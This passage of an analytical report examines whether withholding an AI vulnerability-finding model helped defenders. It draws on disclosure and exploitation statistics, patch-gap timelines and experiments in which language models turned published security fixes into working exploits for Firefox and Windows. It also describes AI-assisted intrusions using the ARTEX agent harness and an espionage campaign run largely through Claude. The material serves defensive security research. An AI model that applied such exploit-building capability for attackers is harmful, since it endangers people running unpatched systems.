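The options in the table also don't match Anthropic's choice in April, because all three forms of release end with downloadable weights. Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to the public while still running it on its own computers, which would have avoided much of the permanent harm that counts against open weights in the calculation. The head-start formula still applies, because it depends only on when attackers can use the capability.

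Better estimates would need data that nobody has collected. Commey lists six missing inputs, including how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into installed protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who could act only after a public release. Benchmark lags give only a rough idea of how long attackers take to get a substitute.

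## Did defenders with early access get ahead of attackers?

How much a head start helps defenders depends on the repairs they make during it. The best evidence on those repairs comes from Mosk's study of the firms that received Mythos Preview. In the six months after the launch, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not measurably change.

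### How the comparison works

Disclosures were rising across the software industry in 2026, so simply comparing counts before and after Mythos Preview would overstate its effect. Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something with the change over the same months in a group that didn't. Suppose firms with access go from disclosing 30 flaws a month to 90, while firms without it go from 10 to 15. Disclosures tripled in the first group and grew by half in the second, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 divided by 1.5). This estimate is right only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without the model.

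The group with access has 13 firms: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers. Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models, so none could join later. A second comparison group has 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these may have gained access when the programme expanded on 2 June, so comparisons with them stop at the end of May.

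Mosk counted disclosures in the public CVE records and in a Chinese national database. The study used the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues to track exploitation, which it dated from the first public evidence of an attack. It counted a flaw as a zero-day if that evidence appeared on or before the day the flaw was published.

The two groups' disclosures did not diverge in the months before access, and a test using a pretend launch date one year earlier found no effect. Mosk also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules after the launch, a change that would have made the firms with access look better by comparison. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193.

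### More flaws, and more serious ones

The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their previous number. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of memory errors, which a model can confirm by making the program crash.

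Most of the extra flaws the firms published were probably new discoveries rather than old reports they had held back. To check this, Mosk measured the time between a firm reserving a CVE identifier for a flaw and publishing the flaw. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise.

The growth was very uneven. The table gives average disclosures per month for a few of the firms.

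| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (access) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google (access) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple (access) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation (access) | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei (barred) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

The average firm with access published four times as many flaws as before because Microsoft and Google account for so much of the total. The 120% estimate is lower partly because it weights each firm's proportional change equally, so Google counts for no more than the Linux Foundation.

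### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

The estimate shrinks under some of Mosk's other comparisons.

| Comparison | Period | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 best-known Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 separated out | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 63% |
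| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

The 40% figure covers only the first two months of access, so it challenges the headline result less than it seems to. The comparison with Chinese firms also gives modest rises for those months, about 27% in the first and 68% in the second. The larger effect appears only from June, when Mosk no longer had a reliable group of non-Chinese firms to compare with.

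Some of that group also had access before June. Mosk places Cloudflare in the comparison group, but Cloudflare was evidently one of the unnamed organisations that received Mythos Preview at the launch. Anthropic described what Cloudflare had found with the model in its May progress report. Any such overlap makes the effect of access look smaller than it was.

The Opus 4.6 row matters more for the argument about withholding. Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's restricted model or its public ones, including Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February. Once Mosk allowed for Opus 4.6, a substantial part of the advantage was associated with that model, which any firm outside the barred countries could buy.

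Many of the new reports also came from people without access. Before the launch, the average firm with access published about 4 flaws a month that its own team had found, and afterwards it published 32. Outside reports rose from about 18 a month to 54, which is a smaller increase in proportion but a larger one in number. Some of these outside reports probably came from Anthropic or from partners searching each other's code, but most independent researchers had only public tools.

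Money may also explain part of the rise. Epoch AI points out that the partners received large usage credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl had scanned their code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one more vulnerability, of low severity. The model's advantage in finding flaws seems to have been small for heavily searched code like curl's.

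The rise in disclosures extended well beyond the 13 firms. On 2 July, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that 21 large vendors and open-source projects had published about 1,500 high- or critical-severity CVEs in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the launch. Epoch AI (2026) later revised that pre-launch record from about 440 to 490, which lowered June's multiple to just over three. July's total was about 2,500, five times the revised pre-launch record.

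The increase then continued among vendors of every size. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 5,649 new CVEs of all severities in April and 17,223 in November. By November many developers had strong models, some of which anyone could download, so the later figures are weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular.

CVE counts are also an imperfect measure of discovery, because people decide what to publish and when. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 organisations that issue the most CVEs and found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by late May, 400 of them serious, but published barely one CVE a month from June to September. The bugs were in Cloudflare's own systems, and a company that repairs its own online service often has no reason to issue a CVE,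 since customers have nothing to install.

Early access probably helped the selected firms find between 40% and 120% more flaws. But Mosk's study measures the effect of having the model, not the effect of withholding it from everyone else. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public on 7 April, Microsoft and Google could still have searched their code with it, but without the head start that withholding it could have given them.

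### Outside researchers moved to other code

Independent researchers who searched the selected firms' products suddenly had to compete with in-house teams using a stronger model. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and sorted them by how much of that year's work was in the selected firms' code.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to report something in any given month, so they had changed targets rather than given up.

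If Mosk's explanation is right, the programme also helped firms outside it, because skilled people moved on to software that Mythos Preview had not yet searched. This would partly answer the complaint that Glasswing protected only Anthropic's chosen partners.

However, the effect on each person was small. The 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on the selected firms' code found about one fewer flaw per person in that code every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, because their finds in that code were already gradually falling during 2025.

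Outsiders as a whole did not abandon the selected firms either, since outside reports to them tripled. Most of that growth came from newcomers with no credits in 2024. An established researcher might therefore have left because of the many new bug hunters with public AI tools, as well as the vendor's in-house team.

### What happened to the flaws once someone had found them

Finding more flaws helps little if repairs fall behind. Mosk looked for delays in the Zero Day Initiative's records, which show when it sends each report to a vendor and when the fix comes out. The firms with access did not become slower at fixing these reports, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also checked Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux software and pass it to users. Their median time to ship a fix for the selected firms' flaws remained one day.

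These measurements leave out the many flaws that nobody had fixed or disclosed yet. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Most were still secret because the usual 90 days for a fix had not passed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that pace they would need 21 months to disclose 10,000 flaws, although the 10,000 come from a larger group of organizations and some will never receive a CVE. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch flaws rather than how fast they could find them.

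The backlog is easiest to see in open-source software, which Anthropic has searched itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that check | 5,087 |
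| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If the unchecked findings are real as often as the checked ones, the models have found more than 35,000 real flaws and maintainers have fixed fewer than 2% of them. That calculation is rough because the security firms checked the most serious findings first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" also includes flaws somebody else had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

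By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason was weaker by November because the programme was almost seven months old, though new reports were still arriving.

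Companies that own the code they search have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Anthropic's public model Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In the head-start calculation, deployment is much faster for a company with paid engineers than for a volunteer with a backlog of reports. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

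Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers it would not explain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger of open-source findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The dashboard at that time listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed 202.

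Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is too few to estimate a rediscovery rate, but it shows that unreported flaws don't all stay secret.

### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but about the same number

Mosk found no sign that publishing thousands of extra flaws led to more n-day attacks. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the selected firms' flaws than before.

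| Compared with | What attackers did | Share before the launch | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | Exploited the flaw within a month of publication | 1.4% | Down 0.9 points |
| Chinese firms | Exploited it within three months | 1.7% | Unclear |
| Chinese firms | Used it as a zero-day | 1.2% | Down 0.8 points |
| Large non-Chinese firms | Exploited it within a month | 1.6% | Unclear |
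| Large non-Chinese firms | Exploited it within three months | 1.9% | Down 1.2 points |
| Large non-Chinese firms | Used it as a zero-day | 1.4% | Down 0.9 points |

"Unclear" means the estimate also showed a fall, but chance could easily explain it. The most consistent result in the table is the fall in the zero-day share, which was about 70% in one comparison and 60% in the other. Because only 13 firms received access, Mosk treats the decline as "suggestive rather than established".

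The comparison with Chinese firms is the weaker of the two. During the period, attackers exploited only eight flaws in those firms' products within three months of publication, compared with 59 for the firms with access, so a few more or fewer cases could change the result.

These falls do not show that early access prevented attacks, because the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. The firms with access had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

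The share fell because firms disclosed more flaws. Suppose a group of firms discloses 300 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 2%. The firms then get a better search tool and disclose 600, and attackers again exploit 6. The share has halved to 1%, but customers suffer as many exploited flaws as before. If the tool had prevented half the attacks, attackers would have exploited 3 of the 600.

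Dilution affects the zero-day share in particular, because a model finds flaws by reading code, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Adding many such flaws will lower that share almost automatically. Similar dilution was happening across the industry before Mythos Preview existed. Garrity found that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026.

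The result shows that the extra flaws were mostly latent. They were real and often serious, but there is no evidence that attackers were using them. Fixing them is worthwhile because an attacker might have found them later, perhaps with a model like GLM-5.3. But fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it.

The extra flaws seem to have been dangerous enough to interest attackers. EPSS, a widely used system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, gave the later flaws about the same scores as the earlier ones. But its early scores depend largely on the type of flaw, so they partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks. Public exploit code for the selected firms' flaws also became about two-thirds more common, in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers had more flaws to choose from but did not exploit more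 of them, which fits the view that they already had enough ways to break in.

The finding of no change is imprecise. The comparison behind it ends with flaws published in May, so it covers only two months after the launch. Mosk's best estimate is a fall of about a third in flaws exploited within three months. The margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly two-fifths, so the data are compatible with a valuable reduction in attacks, no change, or a moderate increase.

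The timing also makes a benefit harder to find, because before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Detection depends partly on security teams at the firms with access, although Mosk found a similar pattern using only CISA's catalogue. The study records when a vendor published a fix, but not when users installed it.

### What would show that repairs prevented attacks

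If defenders are finding flaws before attackers can use them, the number of zero-days in their products should fall, and by more than in other vendors' products. The selected firms are useful to check because their products account for many zero-days. Of the 90 that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, 48 were in products from Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, a news report on the same data. That is four a month, the same as Mosk's figure for all the firms with access.

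A rough calculation suggests that the extra repairs would prevent about 14 zero-days over a year, or just over one a month. At 470 extra flaws a month, the selected firms would have disclosed about 2,300 in the five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The calculation assumes that attackers would otherwise have found 6% of these within a year, which is close to RAND's rediscovery rate, and used one in ten of those they found. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and so is the assumption that users installed the fixes promptly.

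A fall of that size could easily go unnoticed in six months of data. At four zero-days a month, the firms would expect 24 in six months. Preventing one a month would leave 18, but chance alone would produce 18 or fewer about one time in eight. Over two years, the same improvement would mean 72 zero-days instead of 96, and chance alone would produce 72 or fewer only about one time in a hundred. Halving the number of zero-days would show up much sooner.

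The months after August 2026 are the most informative, because attackers then had a model that might help them find the same flaws as defenders. If early access put defenders ahead, zero-days in those months should be rarer in products whose makers had already searched for flaws and fixed them than in similar products that nobody had searched. This comparison is getting harder to make as fewer vendors remain without access to strong models.

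Other evidence could answer the question with fewer cases. When investigators recover an attacker's private collection of exploits, they can check how many had stopped working because of fixes that Mythos Preview prompted, and whether the attacker had planned to use them. After fixing a flaw, vendors can search old logs for earlier attempts to exploit it. Exploit brokers' prices would also help, since zero-days in a well-fixed product should become more expensive as fewer remain.

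Researchers could also test the idea by giving GLM-5.3 the versions of programs that were current in March 2026 and asking it to find and exploit flaws. They would need to choose flaws whose details were not public when the model was trained. The share of its working exploits that fail on the repaired versions would indicate how much the early repairs reduced the exploits available to attackers who have that model.

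## Do fixes reach users before attackers can exploit them?

A fix protects only the computers that have installed it. Once published, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which can help them attack computers that haven't installed it yet. Defenders who use a withheld model to find a flaw months before anyone else can therefore lose that lead in the weeks after they publish the fix.

A fix for the FreeBSD flaw, for example, shows which block of memory is too small and what kind of message overflows it. Finding such details by comparing the old and new code, called patch diffing, used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit.

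### What a model can do with a fix

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI speeds this up. They gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with copies of the engine from before and after each fix, and 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for Windows, so the models had to compare the compiled programs. Each model had to crash the old version by triggering the flaw, then turn the crash into a working exploit. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest public model tested, which ran with its safeguards off.

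| Model | Firefox crashes | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, while Mozilla took more than two weeks to ship the version containing the fix. As in Anthropic's April test, the Firefox exploits worked only against the engine, not the complete browser. The eight Windows exploits, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine, cost $15,700 in total.

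In June 2026, withholding Mythos Preview kept a valuable skill from attackers. Public models could often work out which flaw a fix repaired, but they could seldom write an exploit for it.

The Windows test also exposed a problem with how organisations decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Organisations that postpone low-rated fixes may be relying on an estimate of which flaws human experts would bother to exploit.

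### How long each stage takes

To protect users from a flaw, people have to find it, confirm it, fix the code, release the fixed version and install it. The available figures cover different software, and some combine several of these steps.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Several hours for Mythos Preview in the FreeBSD case |
| Confirming, fixing and shipping | Median of 96 to 119 days for reports through the Zero Day Initiative |
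| Shipping a fix already visible in public code | Median of 19 days for the 18 Firefox fixes |
| Installing on centrally managed Windows computers | 7 days to offer the fix to 90% of them; forced restart on day 11 |
| Installing in organisations generally | Median of 43 days for flaws on CISA's list |
| Updating routers and phones | Often weeks or months |
| Updating devices whose maker no longer supports them | Usually never |

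Separate figures for how long it takes to confirm a flaw are hard to find, but confirmation is slow when reports arrive in bulk. After almost seven months, outside firms had checked only about one in six of the possible flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard.

While a vendor is confirming a flaw and writing the fix, attackers who don't already know about the flaw have to find it without the vendor's help. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand objects to the usual 90-day disclosure deadline because it assumes the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.

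The patch gap is more dangerous because attackers can read the fix before users can install it. Even a user who installs every update immediately is unprotected during this time. Closed software such as Windows mostly avoids this stage because its fixes become visible on the day they ship. After that, protection depends on how soon the owner installs the update.

Owners of vulnerable systems have reasons to delay installing fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT teams often test a fix first in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. A hospital scanner or factory controller may be available for maintenance only at fixed times, or may take software only from its manufacturer. When the manufacturer ends support, the device may stay in use for years without fixes for any flaws found later.

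The fastest attackers are well ahead of these schedules. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, 9 hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure, and one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours. These are extreme cases compared with VulnCheck's median of 80 days, but that median dates from before anyone could download a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

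### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested what an attacker with a downloadable model could do during the patch gap. The experiment, described by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 and was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers gave the model a Firefox release, a few simple tools and only the information public on the day of that release. They told it to look for security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, then left it to work alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, adds that Mozilla had described these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to recognise which changes mattered for security.

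The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards interfered.

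Those six releases covered 40 days, or just under a week each. If an attacker had started on the day of each release and needed the full 48 hours, they would have had a working attack for 28 of the 40 days, for about $6,000 in computing. They would still have had to get victims to visit the page.

The result is less alarming than it first appears because the $1,000 excludes preparation and the researchers were skilled. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic offline test environment. A beginner might not get as far, although an experienced criminal could prepare once and then reuse the setup.

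The published fixes were also not enough for the model to reach the file in the most recent releases. It needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other defences. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 found this second flaw again in every attempt. Several of the six successes relied on it, so the six results are not independent. It is also worrying that the model kept finding the flaw, because any attacker running GLM-5.3 might have found it too.

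### Mozilla's response and the failure against Chrome

Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder but don't claim that it ends them.

Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026) summarises a broader plan that Mozilla set out at about the same time. The plan relies on Firefox's layers of defence. Each web page runs inside a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page's process and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the sandbox escapes Mythos Preview found are useless until something else has compromised the page. Mozilla intends to publish fixes for different layers at different times, so that the dangerous periods don't overlap.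 An attacker who reads the published fixes would then learn only one of the two kinds of flaw they usually need.

The plan should help against attackers who can only copy from fixes. It is limited because some models can find flaws without a published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with the missing half in Epoch AI's experiment. Staggering will work better as Mozilla removes the flaws that such models can find unaided. Early access to stronger models was meant to help with that. Mozilla hasn't given a date for the change and says it doesn't want to slow down repairs.

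Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome but didn't get a comparable attack. It had spent a similar amount on Firefox, and GLM-5.3 did well on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine when testers ran the engine by itself. The failure therefore probably came from Chrome's other layers and the absence of a convenient second flaw, rather than from a smaller effort or a lack of skill with the engine. If so, a browser's safety during the patch gap depends on which other flaws remain unfixed as well as on how quickly it ships fixes.

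This explanation is a guess based on one failed attempt. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. Anyone has been able to download that model since November.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

An old flaw can cause enormous damage even when a fix is released before the exploit is published. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly because the NSA had learned that its tools were stolen and warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

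The WannaCry ransomware appeared on 12 May, which Xiao and colleagues count as 59 days after the fix. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone opening a file. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England.

Secrecy let the NSA spy with the exploit for years and kept it from ordinary criminals until April 2017. Secrecy was less effective against other states. The security firm Symantec later found that a Chinese espionage group had been using closely related NSA tools since at least March 2016.

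Because the NSA kept the flaw secret, the public also had less time to repair it. If the NSA had reported it in 2012, Microsoft could have fixed it while it still supported Windows XP, and owners would have had five years to install the update. By 2017 Microsoft no longer supported XP, and it released a public fix for XP only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

Everyone else had a month to install the fix before the exploit became public, and another four weeks before the worm. That was enough time for computers that updated automatically. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available since March, so the main failure was that their owners hadn't installed it. NotPetya, a destructive program that caused billions of dollars in damage, could still use the exploit on 27 June, 105 days after the fix. It also stole passwords, which let it spread from an unrepaired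 computer to repaired ones on the same network.

Glasswing's partners report flaws instead of keeping them for spying, but users may have less time to install their fixes than they had to install Microsoft's, because attackers who can work out an exploit from a fix don't have to wait for a leak. A model with Mythos Preview's skill might have reconstructed something like EternalBlue from Microsoft's fix long before 14 April. This is uncertain because Anthropic's Windows test covered only flaws that help an attacker who already has access to the machine, while EternalBlue worked over a network.

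### How fixes can supply attackers who lack the model

AI has greatly increased the number of fixes that attackers can study. Mozilla began using Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models in February, and Antipov reports that it has since issued more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 167 fixes in Firefox 159 and 52 in a Chrome update released around the same time. Part of the growth in listed flaws comes from a change in how Mozilla reports them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its staff find, where it used to group them.

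After a restricted model finds a flaw and the vendor publishes a fix, an attacker with a weaker model can work backwards from the fix, which is easier than finding the flaw. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes for flaws that stronger models discovered to build exploits.

Suppose a browser maker publishes 10 fixes a month and ships each one to users 19 days later, and that attackers can exploit 2 of every 18 fixed flaws, as Opus 4.8 did with Firefox's engine. Attackers would then have, on average, 0.7 exploitable flaws that users can't yet repair (10 × 2/18 × 19/30). If the maker published 70 fixes a month, the average would rise to 4.9.

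| Fixes per month | Patch gap | Average number of exploitable flaws | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 days | 0.7 | 50% |
| 70 | 19 days | 4.9 | 99% |
| 70 | 7 days | 1.8 | 84% |
| 70 | 2.7 days | 0.7 | 50% |

The last column assumes that the flaws are independent. Publishing seven times as many fixes requires a gap one-seventh as long to keep the danger the same. Moving to weekly releases recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

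The extra danger ends for people who update, since the fix removes the flaw for good, but it persists for people who can't. At the rediscovery rates from 2017, a year of attackers' own efforts would have turned up only 6% to 20% of the flaws found by a withheld model. Fixes remove those flaws from updated computers, but they also reveal the rest to attackers, and all of them remain on a router that will never receive another update. Fixing flaws in bulk therefore moves some of the risk from well-maintained systems to neglected ones that share the same code.

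Withholding Mythos Preview reduced this side effect for a while, because Mozilla and other vendors could publish fixes while most attackers lacked the best tool for turning them into exploits. The release of GLM-5.3's weights ended much of that protection. Mosk found no rise in n-day attacks on the Glasswing firms, but the vulnerabilities in that comparison date from before the release. In November the German site Dr. Web reported that Google had for the first time identified an AI system that turns fixes into exploits without human help.

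### Ways to close the gap

Shipping fixes faster is the most direct remedy. Mozilla announced in July that users would no longer wait a month for each new version (Sood, 2026, *Firefox is doubling its update pace*), and both Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. But a browser needs several days of testing before release, and a rushed fix can introduce a new flaw.

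A developer can instead keep the fix private until it ships, which removes the patch gap. This is harder for open-source projects, which depend on outsiders to review their code. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the OCaml programming language, published a fix in August so that more people would look at it. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that his server recorded attempts to exploit the same kind of flaw about ten minutes later. This may have been a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try common attacks on web servers. Still, publishing the fix early put users at risk, because his own AI agent had built a working exploit from a vague hint in less than a minute, and users could not install the fix until two weeks after it was public.

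Private fixes don't shorten the delay after release, as the Windows experiment shows. The longer a developer waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw, which is why the Linux kernel's developers treat flaws found with AI as already public.

Holding back the explanation of a fix is a milder measure. Mozilla keeps its bug reports closed until most users have updated. It has also resumed withholding regression tests, which check that an old flaw hasn't returned and can show an attacker how to trigger it. This probably slows attackers, but not by much if they have a strong model. When Xiao and colleagues removed those tests from the material they gave Mythos Preview, it still triggered 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws.

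Automatic updates help most on phones, browsers and home computers, where a restart causes little disruption. They would have prevented most WannaCry infections. Companies are more cautious about automatically updating important systems, and they have some reason to be. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An organisation can reduce that risk by updating a small group of machines first, but the wait before updating the rest needs to be hours or days, not weeks.

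Some systems need protection that doesn't depend on a fix. One option is virtual patching, in which a network filter blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw while the faulty software keeps running. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists it among proposals for open-source projects. The owner of an unsupported device can usually only filter its traffic, disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

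Xiao and colleagues favour reducing the number of exploitable flaws. Developers can rewrite critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, or add protections that block a whole class of exploits. Preventing a flaw also avoids the need to release a fix that attackers could study. This work takes years, and it can't protect devices already in use that nobody updates.

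## Did attacks rise once comparable models could be downloaded?

If withholding Mythos Preview was slowing attackers, exploitation should have risen once they could download a model nearly as good. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, so the following months are a rough test. Attacks using AI rose, but the attackers investigators have studied mostly ran cheaper models and often got in through stolen credentials and carelessly granted permissions. The rise is therefore weak evidence that withholding Mythos Preview's exploit-writing skill had slowed attackers.

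### Attackers' use of AI before GLM-5.3

Attackers were already using more AI before the release. On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that over the previous year attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and had begun deploying malware that used it to alter its own behaviour while running. That same month, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September, in which attackers had Claude carry out most of the operation. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk users did. The campaign differed in that an AI agent coordinated the techniques.

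In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group described "industrial-scale" use of AI. But in September, its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reported that only the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simple prompts to agents that do the work themselves.

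Some of the autumn's rise would therefore have happened without GLM-5.3. To say how much, researchers would need a consistent monthly count of AI-assisted attacks from before and after the release.

Anthropic's restrictions on its strongest models seem to have held during this period. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. However, Anthropic can't count the users it failed to catch, and Fable had been public only since June.

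### What investigators reported in the autumn

Many of the autumn's attackers used ARTEX, an open-source harness that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it work through an intrusion with little supervision. A Chinese security engineer published it in August, the same month Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After attackers began to misuse it, he denied responsibility for their crimes and took it down (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*), but other people had already made copies. In early November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that 1,465 computers running copies were exposed to the internet. Some of them may belong to legitimate security testers, for whom ARTEX was nominally built.

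On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers had used the tool since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. They took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Attackers also broke into a backup service run by ConnectWise, which supplies IT management software, and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

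Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to hacking frameworks such as ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none of the weaknesses they used were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some still caused downtime, and others left attackers with a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

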